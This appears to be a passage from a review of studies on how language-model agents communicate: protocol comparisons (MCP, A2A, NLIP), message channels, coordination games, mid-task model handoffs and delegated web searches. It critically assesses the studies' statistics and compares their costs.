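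Even the largest of these gaps is small compared with the time a model takes to write. The whole sequence, including the model's work, took 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 781 with Python-A2A and 859 with A2A-SDK. The researchers ran requests one at a time, so a busy system could behave differently. They measured only latency, so an agent that replied quickly would have scored well even if it had misunderstood the request.

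### One agent with MCP, five with A2A

MCP and A2A do different jobs, so a tester can't simply swap one for the other. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared an MCP system and an A2A system that answer questions about open-source software, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The MCP system had one agent with four data tools. The A2A system had a coordinator that delegated to four specialist agents, each with one data source. A third system chose between the two by looking for keywords. Each of the three systems answered 30 questions five times, for a total of 450 runs.

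| Questions | Seconds: MCP / A2A | Tokens: MCP / A2A | Price in cents: MCP / A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8.9 / 19.8 | 4,671 / 1,988 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| Medium | 30.3 / 36.0 | 9,965 / 6,420 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| Complex | 51.8 / 45.1 | 34,959 / 11,318 | 13.0 / 7.9 |

The token saving on complex questions is large and almost certainly real. It comes from having five contexts instead of one, because the single agent kept every tool's response in its context while each specialist saw only the responses to its own tool calls. Specialists connected by ordinary function calls would probably have saved about as much, and so might a single agent that deleted each response after using it. The comparison tested neither setup, so it can't show that A2A caused the saving.

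The evidence for the crossover in speed is weaker. Dobrovolskyi calls it statistically significant, but the reported effect size for complex questions, with 50 runs per system, implies a *p*-value of about 0.01. The paper's correction for nine tests raises that to about 0.11. The 50 runs also come from only ten questions, so they are not independent.

On medium questions, the A2A system used fewer tokens but cost more, because more of them were output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens.

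A program compared the numbers in the answers with the source data and found no errors in any run, so a protocol had no errors to prevent in either system. The program checked only numbers that appeared in an answer, so it would probably have passed an answer that left out a number.

None of these three comparisons measured misunderstanding. A misread message could have lowered a quality score in *ProtocolBench*, but so could a late message or a reasoning mistake, and nobody could have told which was the cause.

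### Direct messages, broadcasts and shared files

Other studies keep the software the same and change how agents exchange information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents. The tasks ranged in difficulty from finding the largest number in a list to sorting the whole list. Agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone, or read and write shared files. Every agent had to submit an answer for the full data set, and the score was the share of agents that got it right.

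| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The best method depended on the model, even though the information was the same in every column. The researchers describe shared files as the weakest method in most cases, but on these averages that is true only for DeepSeek. Token use was also unequal. GPT-OSS scored 6 points higher with direct messages than with broadcasts, but it wrote nearly four times as much text, about 580 tokens per round compared with about 150.

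The researchers ran each combination of task, team size, method and model once, so each figure in the table is based on 180 runs. The 1.5-point advantage for broadcasts with DeepSeek could easily be due to chance.

On the hardest tasks, with enough data for ten agents, a single GPT-OSS agent given all the data (the full-information baseline) was right 60% of the time, compared with 9% for teams of ten. Dividing the data therefore accounted for most of the teams' errors at that size.

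To find out why, Liu and colleagues classified failures in about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. The types overlap:

- In 112 runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after getting data from 28 of 100.
- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly, for example by answering 619 instead of 620.

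Two annotators agreed closely on these labels (a kappa of 0.87), but the labels don't isolate miscommunication. An agent that submits too early has failed to get information, which is close to the failure to ask described earlier. Different answers are only a symptom, since one arithmetic error by one agent out of 100 is enough to produce them. No label separates an agent that misread a number in a message from one that read it correctly but added wrongly.

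Some form of verification appeared in 98.7% of successful runs and 95.9% of failed ones, so its presence explains little of the difference between them. A protocol that only required these agents to verify would barely have changed their behavior.

They also tested three additions to DeepSeek's instructions in the direct-message setting. A reminder repeated the available communication actions in every round, a planning round let agents discuss a strategy before exchanging data, and a workspace hint suggested keeping shared notes.

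| Instructions | Easiest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 39.9% | 11.5% |
| With reminder | 65.1% | 41.3% | 12.1% |
| With planning round | 64.3% | 47.2% | 17.8% |
| With workspace hint | 63.7% | 44.6% | 14.9% |

The reminder's gains of 0.6 to 2.2 points are no evidence that it works. If each score again comes from ten tasks at six team sizes, the standard error of a difference could be as much as 9 points on the easier levels and about 6 on the hardest, though pairing the tasks would reduce it. The planning round's gains of 6 to 7 points on harder tasks are more promising but could also be chance. The reminder also gave the agents no new information. They already knew how to send a message but had trouble knowing when they had received enough.

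### Removing messages altogether

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) asked whether messages help at all. Teams of three agents played a survival game in which they explored, gathered materials, made tools and fought. Some rewards required coordination, such as two agents striking the same target in the same step, or one agent finishing a job soon after another had begun it. The researchers scored these separately from ordinary rewards, each as a percentage of the maximum.

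| Model, on the hardest setting | Coordination: with messages / without | Ordinary tasks: with messages / without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 / 5.3 | 13.8 / 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 8.3 |

There was no placebo arm, but scoring coordination and ordinary rewards separately partly makes up for that. Removing messages mainly lowered the coordination score. If it had simply confused the agents or left them with less to think about, ordinary scores should have fallen sharply too. By contrast, reducing Gemini's reasoning to the lowest setting lowered both its coordination score (to 9.7) and its ordinary score (to 10.3). Removing its private notes lowered coordination to 13.1, a smaller drop than removing messages caused.

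The averages come from 10 games for Gemini and 20 for Gemma, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The result is still good evidence that messages matter when agents must time their actions together. It helps less in choosing a protocol, because hardly anyone would run a team whose members can't communicate. Tessera and colleagues had a model label the messages by purpose, and found that 35.7% of Gemini's messages and 21.7% of Gemma's were for coordinating timing. They didn't count misread messages.

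All six teams that mixed different models had lower coordination scores than the same models averaged in single-model teams, by 3.3 points on average, although five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. The researchers suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning their conventions. That is possible, but the scores would also drop without any misunderstanding if a joint action is only as good as its weakest participant. Reassigning the roles in one team raised its coordination score from 5.0 to 8.6, so who did which job also mattered. Giving mixed and single-model teams the same written list of signals would help separate these explanations.

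### Full history, a summary or nothing

A developer may switch models in the middle of a task because a cheap model is doing badly, or to save money once the hard part is over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the new model should have access to the first model's history of reasoning and tool calls, and in what form. The new model always got the original task and the files as the first model had left them, so only its access to the history varied. The tests covered 500 real programming tasks and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

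The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average price per task.

| What the new model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the old model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the new model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
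| No history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| *Weaker model throughout* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| *Stronger model throughout* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

The baselines differ between directions because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch, and those are the right tasks for judging a handoff.

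A strong model did better without the weak model's history, by 3.1 points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). A weak model did worse without the strong model's history, by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. Each task ran only once in each condition, but the averages cover seven switching points and hundreds of tasks.

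The data-processing inequality implies that an ideal reader could never do worse with the full history than without it, so the strong models were evidently not ideal readers. They may have followed the weak model's mistaken ideas, or the extra text may have distracted them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only distraction could count as miscommunication.

Dropping the history whenever a stronger model takes over would be risky. Here the new model still had the task and the edited files, so it lost only what the first model had learned. If a user had said halfway through not to touch a certain file, the new model would have lost that instruction too. The full history also did much less harm on other kinds of task. With the full history, Opus recovered 47% of the gap between the two Claude models in coding, but 86% in conversations where the requirements arrived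 gradually. Sol recovered 36% of the gap between the GPT models in coding and 96% on web searches.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if Opus had started again without Haiku's work. This would have solved 79.2% of tasks for $0.90, including the money spent on Haiku's discarded work, making it more accurate and cheaper than the full handoff. A test of handoff formats should include a fresh start as a baseline when one is possible.

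In a separate arm, Ganz and colleagues kept Haiku's full history and added a short notice telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. The share of tasks solved rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost rose from $1.62 to $1.67. Chance could explain this small gain, and a summary written by Haiku did slightly better for less than half the cost.

### Questions that change when an agent delegates them

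Stojanovska and colleagues came closest to observing miscommunication, because they examined what delegating agents wrote. In their delegation study, an agent had to find facts such as release years, growth rates and prizewinners' ages. It either searched the web itself or passed each item to a search agent with a fresh context.

Some requests listed book titles without saying that they were books. For the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 sent the searching agent a request for the release year of the song of that name, and the agent correctly answered 2015. The agent had interpreted the message correctly, but GPT-5 had added that the title was a song, which was not in the user's request. In another case, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The novel appeared three times in the searching agent's results, but the agent still answered 1913.

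These guesses were much less reliable for books published after GPT-5's training data ended. When GPT-5 had to delegate the search, 93% of the media it added (such as "novel" or "song") were right for older books and 6% for newer ones. When it did the search itself, the figures were 91% and 63%. A single agent also guesses, but it can compare its guess with what it finds, while an agent searching for another has only the question it was given.

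Delegation also hid failures. When a website refused access to a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate. The delegating agent saw only the searching agent's final reply, not the refusal itself. Telling searching agents to report such failures helped only a little, which suggests that the problem was more than a simple omission. The items may also have differed in difficulty, because the refusals were not assigned at random.

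After receiving a correct reply about a recent fact, delegating agents also sent the same question out again 8.8% of the time.

Across all models and topics, single agents averaged 75% accuracy on recent facts, while teams that had to delegate averaged 66%. The teams were allowed up to twice as many searches and page visits, so a smaller budget can't explain the loss. Many of the separate comparisons are too small to be conclusive, but some are large enough, such as GPT-5's drop on recent growth figures from 89% as a single agent to 35% in a team.

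The study can't show how much of this loss came from distorted questions, because no arm held the questions fixed. An additional arm could test this by having a program pass each item to a searching agent in the user's exact words. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the rewriting had caused the loss, and forwarding the original request would be an easy protocol to adopt.

### The comparisons side by side

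| Study | What varied | Held fixed | Effect | Cost | What it shows about miscommunication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Delivery standard, with its adapter | Model, prompts, plan | 5.25 to 9.29 tasks completed | 9.7 to 13.1 seconds per response | Delivery software may affect results, but nobody checked how agents read messages |
| Sinha and colleagues | NLIP or A2A, library, connection reuse | Workflow, and the machine within each comparison | Answers not scored | 7.9 to 66.1 milliseconds for a light handoff | Nothing, since it measured only latency |
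| Dobrovolskyi | One agent with MCP or five with A2A | Model, questions, data sources | No wrong numbers in any system | 34,959 or 11,318 tokens on complex questions | Nothing, since there were no detected failures to prevent |
| Liu and colleagues | Direct messages, broadcasts or shared files | Tasks and data | 31.5% to 40.4% with DeepSeek; the order depends on the model | Up to four times the output tokens with GPT-OSS | Agents often stop before they have enough information, but misreading and bad arithmetic look the same |
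| Tessera and colleagues | Messages on or off | Model, game, rules | Coordination 17.5 with messages, 5.3 without (Gemini) | About 132 characters per message (Gemini) | Messages help agents act together, but the test does not compare ways of writing them |
| Ganz and colleagues | History given to the new model | Task and edited files | Dropping it added 3.1 to 12.2 points for strong receivers and removed 4.7 to 5.6 for weak ones | $0.81 without history, $1.61 with it (Haiku to Opus) | A complete handoff can do harm, but the test did not include rules given midway |
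| Stojanovska and colleagues | Searching directly or delegating | Model and search tool | 75% direct, 66% with required delegation, on recent facts | Up to twice the search allowance | Senders distort requests and failures go unreported, but their share of the loss is unknown |
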